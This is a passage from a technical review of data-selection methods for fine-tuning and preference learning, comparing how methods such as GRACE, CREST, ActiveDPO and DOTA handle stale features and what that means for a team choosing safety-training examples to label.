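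Tang and colleagues do prove a bound on the error in the importance scores. Let $r$ be the distance from an example to the farthest neighbour used to correct it, $L$ the fastest rate at which true scores change with distance, and $\varepsilon$ the error from searching for neighbours approximately. Then

$$|\text{new error}|\le\tfrac12|\text{old error}|+\tfrac12(Lr+\varepsilon)$$

If $Lr+\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an old error of 0.3 falls to at most 0.2, but an old error of 0.02 could rise to 0.06 because the neighbours' scores are a worse estimate than the stored one. The bound doesn't apply to the activation features, so it gives no guarantee about coverage.

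### GRACE's results on MathInstruct

Tang and colleagues tested GRACE on MathInstruct, which has 262,000 mathematics examples, using low-rank adapters and 10 percent of the usual number of training steps. They averaged accuracy separately over three in-domain tests, whose training portions are part of MathInstruct, and three out-of-domain tests. GRACE had the highest average in both groups on all three models: Phi-2, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

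They also compared facility location with features computed once and with all features recomputed before every epoch. The same comparison for random selection is a useful control, because random selection uses no features.

| Model and tests | Random, chosen once | Random, chosen every epoch | Facility location, chosen once | Facility location, re-embedded every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, in-domain | 22.66 | 20.65 | 21.01 | 22.13 |
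| Llama-2-7B, out-of-domain | 17.57 | 18.80 | 15.54 | 17.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, in-domain | 60.66 | 60.06 | 60.66 | 61.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, out-of-domain | 63.39 | 61.14 | 65.26 | 61.57 |

Out of domain, re-embedding gained 1.9 points on Llama and lost 3.7 on Qwen. Choosing new random examples gained 1.2 points on Llama and lost 2.3 on Qwen, so much of the change may come from training on different examples in each epoch, or from noise, rather than from fresher features. In-domain, re-embedding gained about a point on Llama and half a point on Qwen, while choosing new random examples lowered accuracy on both. This is slightly better evidence that updating the features helps, but the gains are small.

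On Phi-2, re-embedding gained 1.2 points in-domain and less than half a point out of domain. It did worse on biomedical questions and dialogue summaries, where it scored higher in 5 of 18 comparisons (three models and three budgets on each dataset) and lower in 13, with an average loss of about 0.6 points on a measure of overlap with a reference text.

A second experiment is more direct, because every version chooses new examples at each interval and only the updating differs.

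| GRACE version | Phi-2, in-domain | Phi-2, out-of-domain | Llama-2-7B, in-domain | Llama-2-7B, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 48.79 | 51.54 | 23.42 | 23.62 |
| Updates at every interval | 50.08 | 53.03 | 23.19 | 22.57 |
| Updates when the test triggers | 50.54 | 55.27 | 23.89 | 24.05 |

Tang and colleagues give one value for each setting, with no repeated seeds or error bars. If each of the three tests in an average had 1,000 questions and the model answered a quarter of them correctly, the limited number of questions alone would give the average a standard error of about 0.8 points. The Llama results, which differ by 1.5 points at most, therefore can't establish that adaptive updating is better than never updating. The 3.7-point gain on Phi-2 is more convincing, but it could still be partly due to the training seed. Changing the seed in the CDIS experiments had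 effects of about that size, although those runs used only 1,000 examples and may have been noisier.

Tuning the threshold could also favour the adaptive version. Tang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 0.35 and found that moderate ones worked best. A threshold near zero triggers an update almost every time, and one of 0.3 or more almost never does. If they used this comparison to choose the threshold for the main results, the adaptive version had several chances to get a lucky score, while each alternative had one.

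Updating changes the importance scores as well as the activation features, so even a real gain might not come from better coverage. GRACE took longer to run than the simpler methods that select once, but less time than those that rescore the whole dataset at fixed intervals. Its results are a reason to doubt that recomputing more often always helps, but they don't show that its test detects harmful drift.

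### Testing against a predicted loss

CREST, an earlier method from *Towards Sustainable Learning* (Yang, Kang and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), trains on small subsets whose gradients approximate the gradient of the full dataset. The approximation gets worse as the parameters move, so CREST estimates how far they can move before it needs new subsets. To test whether it needs them, it takes a random sample of the training data instead of the examples it has just used.

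CREST does this by predicting the loss with a quadratic function. If training has changed the parameters by $\delta$ since the last selection, the predicted loss is

$$F(\delta)=\mathcal L(\theta)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters at the last selection, $g$ is the average gradient of the selected examples, and $H$ describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. CREST estimates only the diagonal of $H$, because the full matrix would be far too large. It then computes the actual loss $\mathcal L_r$ on a random sample, usually 1 percent of the training data, and finds the relative error of the prediction:

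$$\rho=\frac{|F(\delta)-\mathcal L_r(\theta+\delta)|}{\mathcal L_r(\theta+\delta)}$$

If the prediction is 0.9 and the actual loss is 1.0, $\rho$ is 0.1. CREST keeps its subsets while $\rho$ stays at or below a threshold and chooses new ones when $\rho$ exceeds it.

On the image dataset CIFAR-100, this took 2 percent as many updates as choosing new examples for every batch and kept 98 percent of the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it took 3 percent as many and kept 99 percent. When Yang, Kang and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to judge how pairs of sentences relate, the method took 26 percent as many updates and kept 99 percent of the accuracy. Frequent updates helped early in training but not later. This suggests that a labelling team should check more often after a large change in its training data or method than during a long run of similar rounds.

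On CIFAR-100, a check took about 0.8 seconds and choosing one batch took 0.006 seconds, so checking before every batch would have been wasteful. CREST lengthens the interval between checks as the loss becomes easier to predict. The trade-off is different for a labelling team, because recomputing features for the whole pool takes far more computation than checking a sample.

CREST's test has two weaknesses for safety data. It averages the loss, so the loss on a small category can change a lot without triggering an update. If a category makes up 1 percent of the data and its loss doubles from 1 to 2 while the rest stays at 1, the average rises only to 1.01. CREST also drops examples whose loss has stayed low, which would make it harder to notice if the model later forgot them.

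The test also needs labels. A team can calculate the loss on preference pairs that people have already compared, but not on the unlabelled candidates it is choosing between. CREST's approach could therefore help a team decide when to reselect from the labelled pairs, but not what to label next.

### Correcting stored features

If the sample shows movement, a team may be able to use the sample to correct the remaining features. *A Fresh Take on Stale Embeddings* (Monath, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2024) did this for document retrieval. In that setting, one network embeds questions, another embeds passages, and the system looks for passages whose vectors match the question's. Training changes the vectors of all the passages, and one experiment had 21 million of them.

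They trained a small network $h$ to predict a passage's current vector from its old one. Each training step already embeds a few passages with the current model, which provides pairs of old and new vectors for training $h$ without extra computation. $h$ then updates every stored vector without running the large model again.

The table shows how often the first passage retrieved was correct on Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia. During training, each system used its stored vectors to find wrong passages that looked right, which are useful training examples. At test time, all systems used the fully trained networks.

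| Starting model | Old vectors | Corrected vectors | All passages re-embedded every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, already trained for retrieval | 46.76 | 50.61 | 50.30 |
| T5, not trained for retrieval | 27.65 | 36.65 | 37.34 |

Correction recovered nearly all the benefit of full re-embedding, which required computing 1.68 billion extra passage embeddings. Using the old vectors hurt results much more with T5, probably because T5 had no retrieval training and so had to change more. In separate tests on artificial vectors, Monath and colleagues found that the corrector needed a larger training sample when the vectors had moved further, though about 10 percent of the vectors was generally enough even for large movements.

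Correction is seriously limited for safety training because its only input is the old vector. Two requests with the same old vector get the same corrected vector, even if the model has since learned to distinguish them through safety training. Correction can do better when the old vectors differ slightly, but only if the small network's sample includes examples of that distinction.

The later *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) works in the opposite direction, converting new vectors so that a system can compare them with old ones. Vejendla tried a rotation, a simple linear map and a small neural network, fitting each to old and new vectors for 20,000 of one million items. On three text datasets, these methods recovered 95 to 99 percent of the correct results that full re-embedding would have found. Many of the failures involved rare entities or items on the boundary between topics, which is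 a reason to check rare kinds of harmful request separately.

These figures need independent confirmation. The old and new vectors came from different text encoders, not successive checkpoints of one model, and separately trained encoders have unrelated coordinates. Comparing their vectors without conversion should therefore recover almost none of the correct results, yet Vejendla reports that it recovered 59 to 72 percent.

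### Choosing data within each training batch

Another way to avoid stale features is not to store any. DivBS, introduced in *Diversified Batch Selection for Training Acceleration* (Hong, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), draws a large batch at every training step and trains on a diverse subset of it, which is 32 of 320 examples with the standard settings. It picks the subset by comparing the examples' final-layer gradients under the current model, then discards the gradients after the step.

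DivBS adds up all the gradients in the large batch. It picks the example whose gradient has the largest inner product with this sum, then removes that gradient's direction from the sum before picking again. Suppose the batch has three gradients, (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to (6, 2). DivBS first picks one of the two copies of (3, 0), and the sum becomes (0, 2). The other copy now has an inner product of zero with the sum, so DivBS picks (0, 2) next, whereas choosing the two longest gradients would have taken both copies of (3, 0).

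DivBS reached 73.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 when training on 10 percent of each batch, compared with 70.6 percent for random selection and 77.3 percent for training on all the data. The gain over random selection was larger on a version of the dataset in which some classes were rare, where DivBS reached 31.7 percent and random selection reached 27.0 percent. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 13.9 seconds with DivBS and 13.2 seconds with random selection.

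A team could use DivBS to decide which of its existing labels to train on at each step, but not to choose what people should label. DivBS needs labels for the whole large batch to compute the gradients, so people would have to label all 320 examples for the model to train on 32. The team could pick examples using the model's own guesses as labels, but training would then have to wait for people after every step. Choosing 5,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 157 steps, so if the labels for each batch came back the next working day, the round would last more than seven months. Human labelling works better in large batches, so the team needs features that stay useful for a whole selection.

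### A practical check for a labelling team

Suppose a team starts round three with 200,000 candidates in 20 harm categories and 10,000 labelled examples. It has round-one features for all of them, because it ran the round-one checkpoint on any text added since. It can test whether those features are still good enough as follows.

1. **Draw the sample.** Take 200 random candidates from each category and another 1,000 from the whole pool. The extra 1,000 may include kinds of request that no category describes, or that an automatic classifier has put in the wrong one.
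2. **Re-embed it.** Run the current model on these 5,000 candidates and on the whole labelled set. This takes 15,000 forward passes, about 7 percent of the 210,000 that a full update would take.
3. **Compare neighbours.** Find each sampled candidate's ten nearest labelled examples with the old features and again with the new ones. Record the average share in common for each category.
4. **Compare distances.** Measure the distance from each candidate to its nearest labelled example at both checkpoints, dividing by the median distance at that checkpoint to remove any common change of scale. For each category, report the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum, which is the covering radius within the sample.
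5. **Compare selections.** Run the usual selection method on the sample with the old features and again with the new ones, choosing the same 2.5 percent that the team plans to choose from the full pool. Record the selection overlap.

The whole labelled set needs to be re-embedded, because leaving part of it out could make a well-covered candidate look isolated. Re-embedding all of it also gives step 3 a complete set of possible neighbours. Looking for neighbours within the sample would be less reliable, because most of a candidate's close neighbours in the pool will not be in the sample.

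A sample of 200 gives a fairly precise average for each category. If the neighbour overlap is about 0.8, the margin of error is at most about 6 percentage points. The sample is much less reliable for finding rare outliers. If 1 percent of a category has moved far from every labelled example, the sample will miss all of those items about 13 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent has moved, it will miss them all about 82 percent of the time. The largest distance in the sample is therefore only a lower limit on the covering radius of the pool.

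The old features can still produce a good selection when selection overlap is low. If a group contains 50 nearly identical requests, the old and new selections may include different ones and cover the group equally well. The team should therefore use the new features to measure both selections and a random one. Suppose the 95th-percentile distance is 3.0 for the new selection, 3.1 for the old one and 4.0 for the random one. The old selection has 90 percent of the new one's advantage over random selection, so the team can probably keep the old features even if the overlap is only 0.6.

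These comparisons should use the results for each category as well as the total. Neither CKA nor CDIS's agreement check is a good substitute, because CKA can hide a change in a small group and the agreement check covers only top-ranked candidates.

If only a few categories have changed, the team can re-embed those and keep the old features for the rest. It must then keep features for the labelled set from both checkpoints and compare each candidate only with features from the same checkpoint as its own. When it picks a candidate that has only old features, it should run the current model on that candidate before adding it to the newer set. The two checkpoints may produce distances on different scales, so the team should set a separate labelling budget for each group of candidates instead of ranking all the candidates together.

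None of these studies gives a threshold for preference data. A team can set its own by running the check and a full update together in one round, then seeing how well the sample predicted the difference between the old and new selections over the whole pool. One comparison is only a rough guide, and it is worth repeating if the training method or the kind of data changes.

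## Recomputing features every round in preference learning

If a team recomputes the features of every candidate with the current model before choosing what to label, the features always match the model, and the team does not need to test whether old ones are still usable. If it also generates new responses each round, the text matches the model's current behaviour too. Both steps use compute, and they help only if fresher features lead to better choices of what to label.

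### BADGE recomputes the pool but not the labelled set

BADGE, the method from *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, is an early example of recomputing features every round. In each round it computes a last-layer gradient for every unlabelled example, selects a batch, collects labels, and retrains the model from scratch on everything labelled so far. It picks the first example of the batch at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest example already in the batch.

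BADGE never compares a candidate with examples labelled in earlier rounds, so it doesn't need their features. It relies on training to avoid repeating them. Once the model has learned a labelled example, similar candidates should have short gradients, so BADGE is unlikely to pick many of them. This was reasonable in the original experiments, which used image and tabular data and trained each model until it classified more than 99 percent of its labelled examples correctly. Preference training is less reliable. In the DPO run by Chen and colleagues, the model failed to learn most of the pairs it misranked at the start. BADGE would keep choosing pairs like these, which is useful if the model needs more examples but wasteful if the annotators simply disagree.

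BADGE misses confident mistakes even when its gradients are up to date. If a classifier gives a harmful request a 90 percent chance of being harmless, and the request's activation has length 1, the gradient has length 0.14 when computed with the predicted label and 1.27 when computed with the true one.

### How ActiveDPO chooses pairs

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, apply the idea to preference data and recompute more than BADGE does. Their feature for a pair of responses is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, where the reward is the one that DPO expresses through the language model itself:

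$$\phi_t(x,y_1,y_2)=\nabla r_{\theta_t}(x,y_1)-\nabla r_{\theta_t}(x,y_2)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current checkpoint. The method summarises all the labelled pairs in one matrix:

$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}}\phi_t\,\phi_t^\top$$

A candidate pair's score is $\sqrt{\phi_t^\top V_t^{-1}\phi_t}$, which is large when the pair's gradient points in a direction that few labelled pairs share. The term $\lambda I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix, makes $V_t$ invertible even before the labelled pairs cover every direction.

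Each round has five steps:

1. **Generate responses.** The latest model writes several responses to each prompt, and every two responses to the same prompt form a candidate pair.
2. **Compute the candidates' features.** A backward pass through low-rank adapters gives the gradients. The method shortens each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection and scales it to unit length.
3. **Rebuild the matrix.** The method computes the features of all the previously labelled pairs again with the current model, and builds $V_t$ from them.
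4. **Select a batch.** It takes the pair with the highest score, adds that pair's $\phi_t\phi_t^\top$ to $V_t$, and repeats until the batch is full.
5. **Label and train.** Annotators choose the better response in each pair, and DPO trains the model on the new labels.

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the team has labelled three pairs, all with the feature (1, 0). Then $V_t$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair with the feature (1, 0) scores 0.5, while one with the feature (0, 1) scores 1, so the method picks the second. After the matrix is updated with that pair, a duplicate of it would score about 0.71. Updating the matrix within the batch therefore makes the method less likely to choose 50 versions of the same comparison.

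Adding a pair to the labelled set multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by one plus the square of the pair's score. So the method greedily increases a log-determinant measure of diversity, with gradient differences as the features. Like other log-determinant measures, it doesn't compare the labelled set with the pool, so it can favour an unusual pair that represents no other candidates.

Step 3 matters because old features of the labelled pairs could give the wrong score. In the example, suppose training moves the features of the three labelled pairs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A new candidate at (0, 1) now duplicates them and should score 0.5. With the old matrix, it would score 1, the same as a pair in an entirely new direction.

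The team can score an unlabelled pair without knowing which response people will prefer, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of $\phi_t$ but leaves the score unchanged. But the score leaves out the factor $\sigma(-m)$, the part of the DPO gradient that shrinks as the model learns a pair. A labelled pair therefore counts fully in $V_t$ even if the model failed to learn it or later forgot it.

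Scaling the gradients to unit length improved results on one of the two tasks and made little difference on the other. Lin and colleagues justify this scaling inconsistently, linking longer responses to smaller gradients in one passage and to larger gradients in another. The second claim fits the formula better, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

### The theory does not require fresh features

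Lin and colleagues justify the score with a bound on the model's error. For any pair, the estimated difference in reward is off by at most a constant times the score, plus a small error term. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks, and its extension to transformers is partly conjecture.

The proof starts from features computed with the initial model. It then shows that in a wide enough network, the scores from the initial and current gradients are nearly equal, and adds their difference to the error term. The theory therefore also supports a version of the method that never recomputes its features, with a slightly tighter bound. This is again the kernel regime, where the output gradients hardly change during training.

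Real models may be far from that limit. The difference between the two scores shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the network's width, so halving the difference takes a network about 64 times as wide. The case for recomputing features therefore has to come from experiments.

### What the ActiveDPO experiments compared

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length (the WebGPT dataset). Neither task concerns safety. In each round they drew 1,000 prompts, generated three responses to each, and selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 response pairs for labelling.

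New responses have no human labels, so a reward model trained on human preferences labeled them. A reward model also graded the results, on responses to 100 prompts. The experiments therefore show how efficiently the model learned an automatic judge's preferences, which may be more consistent than people's.

ActiveDPO generally led to higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier methods:

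- APO assumes that reward is a linear function of the features, and takes the features from a separate reward model.
- APLP favours pairs whose two responses have very different estimated rewards.

The comparison with APO can't isolate the effect of fresh features. Lin and colleagues say that only the selection rule varied between methods, but they add in a footnote that their version of APO did not generate new responses with the updated models. ActiveDPO therefore trained on responses written by the current model (on-policy responses), while APO trained on older ones. Any of these differences, or the linear assumption, could explain APO's lower scores.

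The comparison with random selection is fairer and suggests that the selection rule as a whole is useful, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from recomputing the features. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a run with frozen features. Such a run would generate new responses each round as usual, but compute the features of both the new and the labelled pairs with the initial checkpoint. Everything else could stay the same.

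Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of demonstrations, then trained each resulting model with DPO on each of three preference datasets. The same dataset gave one model its best win rate and the other its worst.

This shows that the value of preference data can depend on what a model has already trained on, so a ranking from round one might be wrong by round three. However, the two models had trained on different topics, and successive checkpoints of one model may differ less. The experiment also didn't test whether gradient features would have predicted which dataset suited which model. Lin and colleagues suggest that each model benefited from material missing from its earlier training. If so, a team might have found those gaps by comparing the datasets in a fixed feature space. Lin and colleagues already had one from the separate sentence encoder they used to divide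 the data into topics.

### New responses have no stored features

If a team generates new responses each round, it loses most of the compute savings from storing features, because embedding a new response takes as much compute with an old checkpoint as with the current model. The team can reuse stored vectors only for the labelled pairs, and only if it embeds the new responses with the same old checkpoint.

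Suppose a team runs five rounds, each with 100,000 candidate pairs and 10,000 new labels. Computing features for the candidates takes 500,000 gradient computations, counting one per pair. Recomputing features for the labelled set, which holds 0, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 pairs at the start of successive rounds, adds another 100,000.

| Approach | Candidate pairs | Labelled pairs | Total |
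|---|---|---|---|
| New responses, current model for all features | 500,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| New responses, initial checkpoint for all features | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Unchanged pool, one full pass and four 30 percent refreshes | 220,000 | not counted | 220,000 |

With new responses, using the old checkpoint saves only a sixth of the computation. Partial refresh saves much more, but only because the pool never changes, which means all its responses would come from the round-one model. Recomputing the labelled set as well would raise the total for partial refresh to 320,000. Partial refresh is also untested with a score like ActiveDPO's, which depends on every labelled pair rather than a single target gradient.

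Lin and colleagues argue that human labels usually cost much more than the extra computation, and a rough estimate supports this for small models. In the CDIS experiments, computing one gradient for a 4-billion-parameter model took about 0.4 seconds on an A6000 GPU. Each preference pair has two responses, so computing gradients for 600,000 pairs would take about 130 hours. If an hour of GPU time and a label each cost one dollar, the gradients would cost about 130 dollars and 50,000 labels would cost 50,000 dollars.

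At these prices, accepting worse choices to save computation would make little sense. The tradeoff changes for larger models. If compute grows in proportion to model size, gradients for a model 100 times larger would cost about $13,000. The tradeoff also changes when a reward model supplies labels almost for free, because generating responses and training then account for most of the cost.

### DOTA updates cluster scores

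*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DOTA, a method meant to avoid generating responses that the training won't use. DOTA clusters the questions once and then updates only a score for each cluster.

Similar questions can lead to quite different responses, so clustering the questions by their text alone might group them badly. DOTA generates responses to 3 percent of the questions and uses them to fine-tune a separate text encoder, so that a question's vector is close to the vector of the question together with its responses. It then clusters all the questions by their vectors. These clusters stay fixed for the rest of training, although they reflect responses written by the initial model.

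In each of three iterations, DOTA repeatedly chooses a cluster, generates responses to some of its questions, and uses a reward model to decide which response is better. It measures how badly the current model handles each pair with what Zhang and colleagues call preference perplexity:

$$\text{PFP}=\log\pi(y_l|x)-\log\pi(y_w|x)$$

This is positive when the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. DOTA favours clusters with a high average and adds a bonus for clusters it has rarely sampled. The bonus falls over time, so the method explores widely at first and concentrates on difficult clusters later. It trains on the pairs once it has generated responses to 30 percent of the questions.

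Zhang and colleagues present preference perplexity (PFP) as a low-compute estimate of the length of the DPO gradient, but their derivation doesn't establish this. When the model is close to its reference model, the DPO gradient is approximately a constant times the gradient of the PFP. But a quantity can be large while changing very little with the parameters, so a high PFP doesn't imply a long gradient. The measure is easier to defend as a direct test of whether the model ranks a pair correctly. Like other such tests, it penalises long responses, so a pair can score high just because people preferred the longer response.

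The cluster averages can also go out of date. As printed, the algorithm averages over all the pairs a cluster has produced since training began, and it gets each pair's probabilities without extra computation from the model that generated the responses. Suppose a cluster produced 900 pairs with an average of 10 in the first iteration. The model then learns the topic, and the next 100 pairs average 0. The overall average is still 9, so DOTA would still treat the cluster as difficult. Averaging only over recent pairs would fix this.

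The results suggest that a team may not need a fresh score for every candidate. The table shows accuracy with Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs. The objective tests cover general knowledge, mathematics and coding, and the open-ended tests use subjective judgments of responses.

| Training data | Questions with new responses | Compute ($10^{18}$ operations) | Objective tests | Open-ended tests |
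|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 30% | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| Everything | 100% | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| Top 30% by preference perplexity | 100% | 10.8 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| DOTA with clusters | 30% | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |

Scoring every question separately took 80 percent more computation than using clusters and did no better. But the clusters also spread the selection over more topics, which may have made up for their less accurate scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping features up to date.

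DOTA would need changes to work with human annotators. It updates a cluster's score after each small sample, and each update requires labels, so a team would have to wait for annotators many times in every round. The team could instead update the scores once per round, using the labels it has just collected.

### Updating the reward model on top of fixed features

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, recompute even less. For each prompt, they collect responses from a fixed pool of 30 language models and choose two of the responses to compare. The model they eventually train doesn't write any of the candidates, so the pool never goes out of date.

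To choose the pair, they predict each response's reward with a group of small neural networks that all take the same features from a frozen language model as input. The average prediction is the estimated reward, and the disagreement between the networks measures uncertainty. After each batch of labels, they retrain the small networks on all the data collected so far. Because the language model is frozen, a team could compute each response's features once, then update its estimates with little compute as labels arrive.

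The drawback is that responses from a pool of other models may not resemble those of the team's own model. If the team's model tends to fail in a particular way, such as giving a short warning and then complying with a harmful request, the pool might rarely include examples of that failure.

*Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own responses. Its method addresses a common problem in RLHF, where the language model changes and starts producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The paper uses Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, so it is one of the few selection experiments on safety data.

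They train several versions of the reward model, use their average reward to train the language model, and save the responses it writes during training. They keep the half of the responses on which the reward models disagree most. From these, they keep the half with the greatest influence on the language model, as estimated by the LESS formula. GPT-4 scores the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and they use the scores to update the reward models. Finally, they train the language model again with the updated reward models.

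Like LESS, the method can favour responses that were useful early in training but no longer are. It also has no diversity rule, so it could choose many similar responses. It runs only once, so it is unclear how well the selection would work over several rounds.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with updating the reward models on a random quarter of the responses. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the average reward on harmlessness prompts, as scored by a larger reward model, was 0.80 with their method and 0.61 with random selection. On helpfulness prompts, it was 0.83 and 0.69.

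There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. The method measures influence on preferred responses from the dataset's test sets, and the evaluation appears to use the same sets, which would give the method an advantage over random selection. The results also depend heavily on the two cutoffs. When Sun and colleagues varied each between 0.3 and 0.7, the harmlessness reward ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, a much larger spread than the difference between the methods.

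### When random selection does as well

Random selection is the natural baseline for judging whether a method that needs more computation is worthwhile. Melikidze and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which two responses a language model would label. The table's first column shows the average gain over the starting model on four tests of a model trained with DPO. The second shows the gain on a test of a separately trained reward model. Differences of less than 0.008 in the first column or 0.02 in the second may be due to chance.

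| Rule for choosing two responses | Gain after DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS: two responses that are probably good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB: a strong response and its closest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS: one probably good and one probably bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

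Three established methods did worse than random selection after DPO, even though they updated their reward estimates after every batch. InfoMax is the closest to ActiveDPO, since both choose the comparisons the model is least certain about. InfoMax's small advantage over random selection for the reward model could be due to chance.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the failures of DTS and MaxMinLCB to how often both pair two good responses, which produces labels with little information about what makes a response bad. The two rules that select pairs with a large gap in quality gave much better results. Random selection did much better with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, than with DPO, but only on large datasets.

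These experiments label one pair for every prompt, so they test the choice of responses but not of prompts. A team could still gain from choosing diverse prompts. But the results suggest that up-to-date uncertainty estimates do not always lead to better labels.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give another reason why such methods can waste labels. They assume that each pair has a fixed feature vector $z$ and that people's preferences depend on $z^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector that the team estimates from its labels. The sign of $z^\top\theta$ determines which response people usually prefer.

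Many methods choose the pair with the widest confidence interval for this quantity. However, a wide interval doesn't matter if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because the team already knows which response is better. Suppose the estimate for one pair is 3, give or take 2, and for another it is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first interval is four times as wide, but only the second includes zero. Zhao and Jun therefore choose the pair with the largest value of

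$$D(z)-|z^\top\hat\theta|$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate and $D(z)$ is half the width of the interval. The first pair gets −1 and the second gets 0.3.

One constructed example has $d$ independent directions, only one of which has a preference close to a tie. If the near-tie has size $\varepsilon$, the number of labels needed grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon^2$ when choosing by width and roughly as $d+1/\varepsilon^2$ with the new rule. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these expressions give 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

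ActiveDPO's score measures only the width, so this criticism applies to it. Recomputing the features wouldn't help, because the score would still not account for how confidently the model already ranks the pair. Adding the estimated difference in reward could help, although Zhao and Jun prove their results for fixed features and a reward that is linear in them.

Zhao and Jun's rule favours comparisons that are close to a tie, while the most successful rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* favour large gaps between responses. This is partly because the goals differ. Zhao and Jun want to predict the preferred response in every pair, including the difficult ones, whereas DPO may learn more from a clear contrast. But large gaps also gave the best reward model in the table, so the difference in goals can't fully explain the conflict. A team that wants to label subtle safety cases, such as a careful partial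 answer against a slightly more revealing one, can't assume that rules tuned for general quality will select them.

Diversity methods also sometimes do worse than random selection, even when their features are up to date. In the BADGE experiments, k-centre selection used freshly computed final-layer features to measure distances from every labelled example. On complex images, it was often worse than random selection when the network was not convolutional, probably because the features were not yet meaningful. It also tended to do well in early rounds but worse than uncertainty-based methods in later ones.

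In the ActiveDPO experiments, APLP did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models, and they expect the same on very noisy datasets. Human judgments of borderline safety cases are likely to be noisy, so a team should keep a randomly selected group of labels in each round for comparison.

### Data that affects later rounds

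Another problem in reinforcement learning is that each example affects which responses the model will write later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) looks at a single round of PPO, the algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, and estimates how much each recorded response or action contributed to the policy update that used it. These estimates can identify harmful training steps, and filtering out bad records can make training more efficient. One of the paper's experiments is on toxicity, which is closer to safety training than the mathematics tasks used in most measurements of stale gradients.

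Restricting the calculation to one round largely avoids old gradients, since the records and the update both belong to the current stage of training. However, the method filters model responses that already have rewards, so a team could use it to decide which of them to train on but not which unlabelled responses to show to annotators.

A score for one round also leaves out later consequences. *RL-IF* (2026) analyses how the outcome of several rounds would change if one record were missing. It divides this change into an optimisation effect, which comes through the parameter updates, and a sampling effect, which comes through the data that the changed model then collects.

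Suppose one label in the first round of safety feedback teaches the model to refuse a type of request. In round two, the model mostly refuses similar requests, so the candidate pool contains few harmful answers for people to correct. If the refusals depend on a particular wording, the pool may no longer show how the model fails when the wording changes. Recomputing every feature in round two would describe this pool accurately but would not recover the missing failures.

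## Measuring diversity in a fixed feature space

A team can keep its features from going out of date by taking them from a model that the safety training doesn't change. This could be a separate text encoder, a small language model, a sparse-autoencoder dictionary built on another model, or the base model that the team's own model started from.

### Comparing rounds directly

Coverage scores from different rounds are directly comparable in a fixed feature space. Suppose the covering radius rises from 3 in round one to 5 in round three. Adding labels can't raise the radius, so the increase must come from candidates that joined the pool after round one, which the team can look up. If the team had taken features from the current model each round, training could also have caused the increase.

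Once the model starts refusing a type of request, the related failures disappear from the pool. Stored vectors still show where those failures were in the feature space, so the team can write new prompts to check whether the failures return under different wording.

With a fixed feature model, the team never has to re-embed the labelled set. It still has to compute features for new responses, but the fixed model can be much smaller than the model in training. Using a 0.5-billion-parameter model instead of a 4-billion-parameter one would cut the computation to roughly an eighth. If the team measures only the diversity of its prompts, and the prompts don't change, it computes the features once.

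### What fixed features can't register

A fixed feature space doesn't change as the model learns, so the coverage score is the same whether or not training on the labels worked. It can also place prompts close together when the trained model treats them differently. For example, two people might request the same phone-tracking code, one to study it in a lab and the other to install it on a partner's phone. An encoder that mostly represents topic would place these requests close together, and a label for one would seem to cover the other. An encoder can also place 20 translations of one request far apart. The team may then label all 20, which wastes labels if the model already treats them alike. These errors support Lin and colleagues' argument for using the model being trained to select data.

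Features from the base model are the same as features computed before the first round of safety training and never updated. They cause no error as long as every vector comes from the base model and the team reads the diversity score as coverage of that model's feature space, not as a description of the current model.

### Fixed features for preference data

In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use fixed features to choose which two responses to a prompt people should compare. They embed each response by averaging the base model's final-layer hidden states, then measure the cosine similarity between responses. They do this once, before DPO begins. They argue that if the embeddings changed during training, a team would have to select and label pairs many times.

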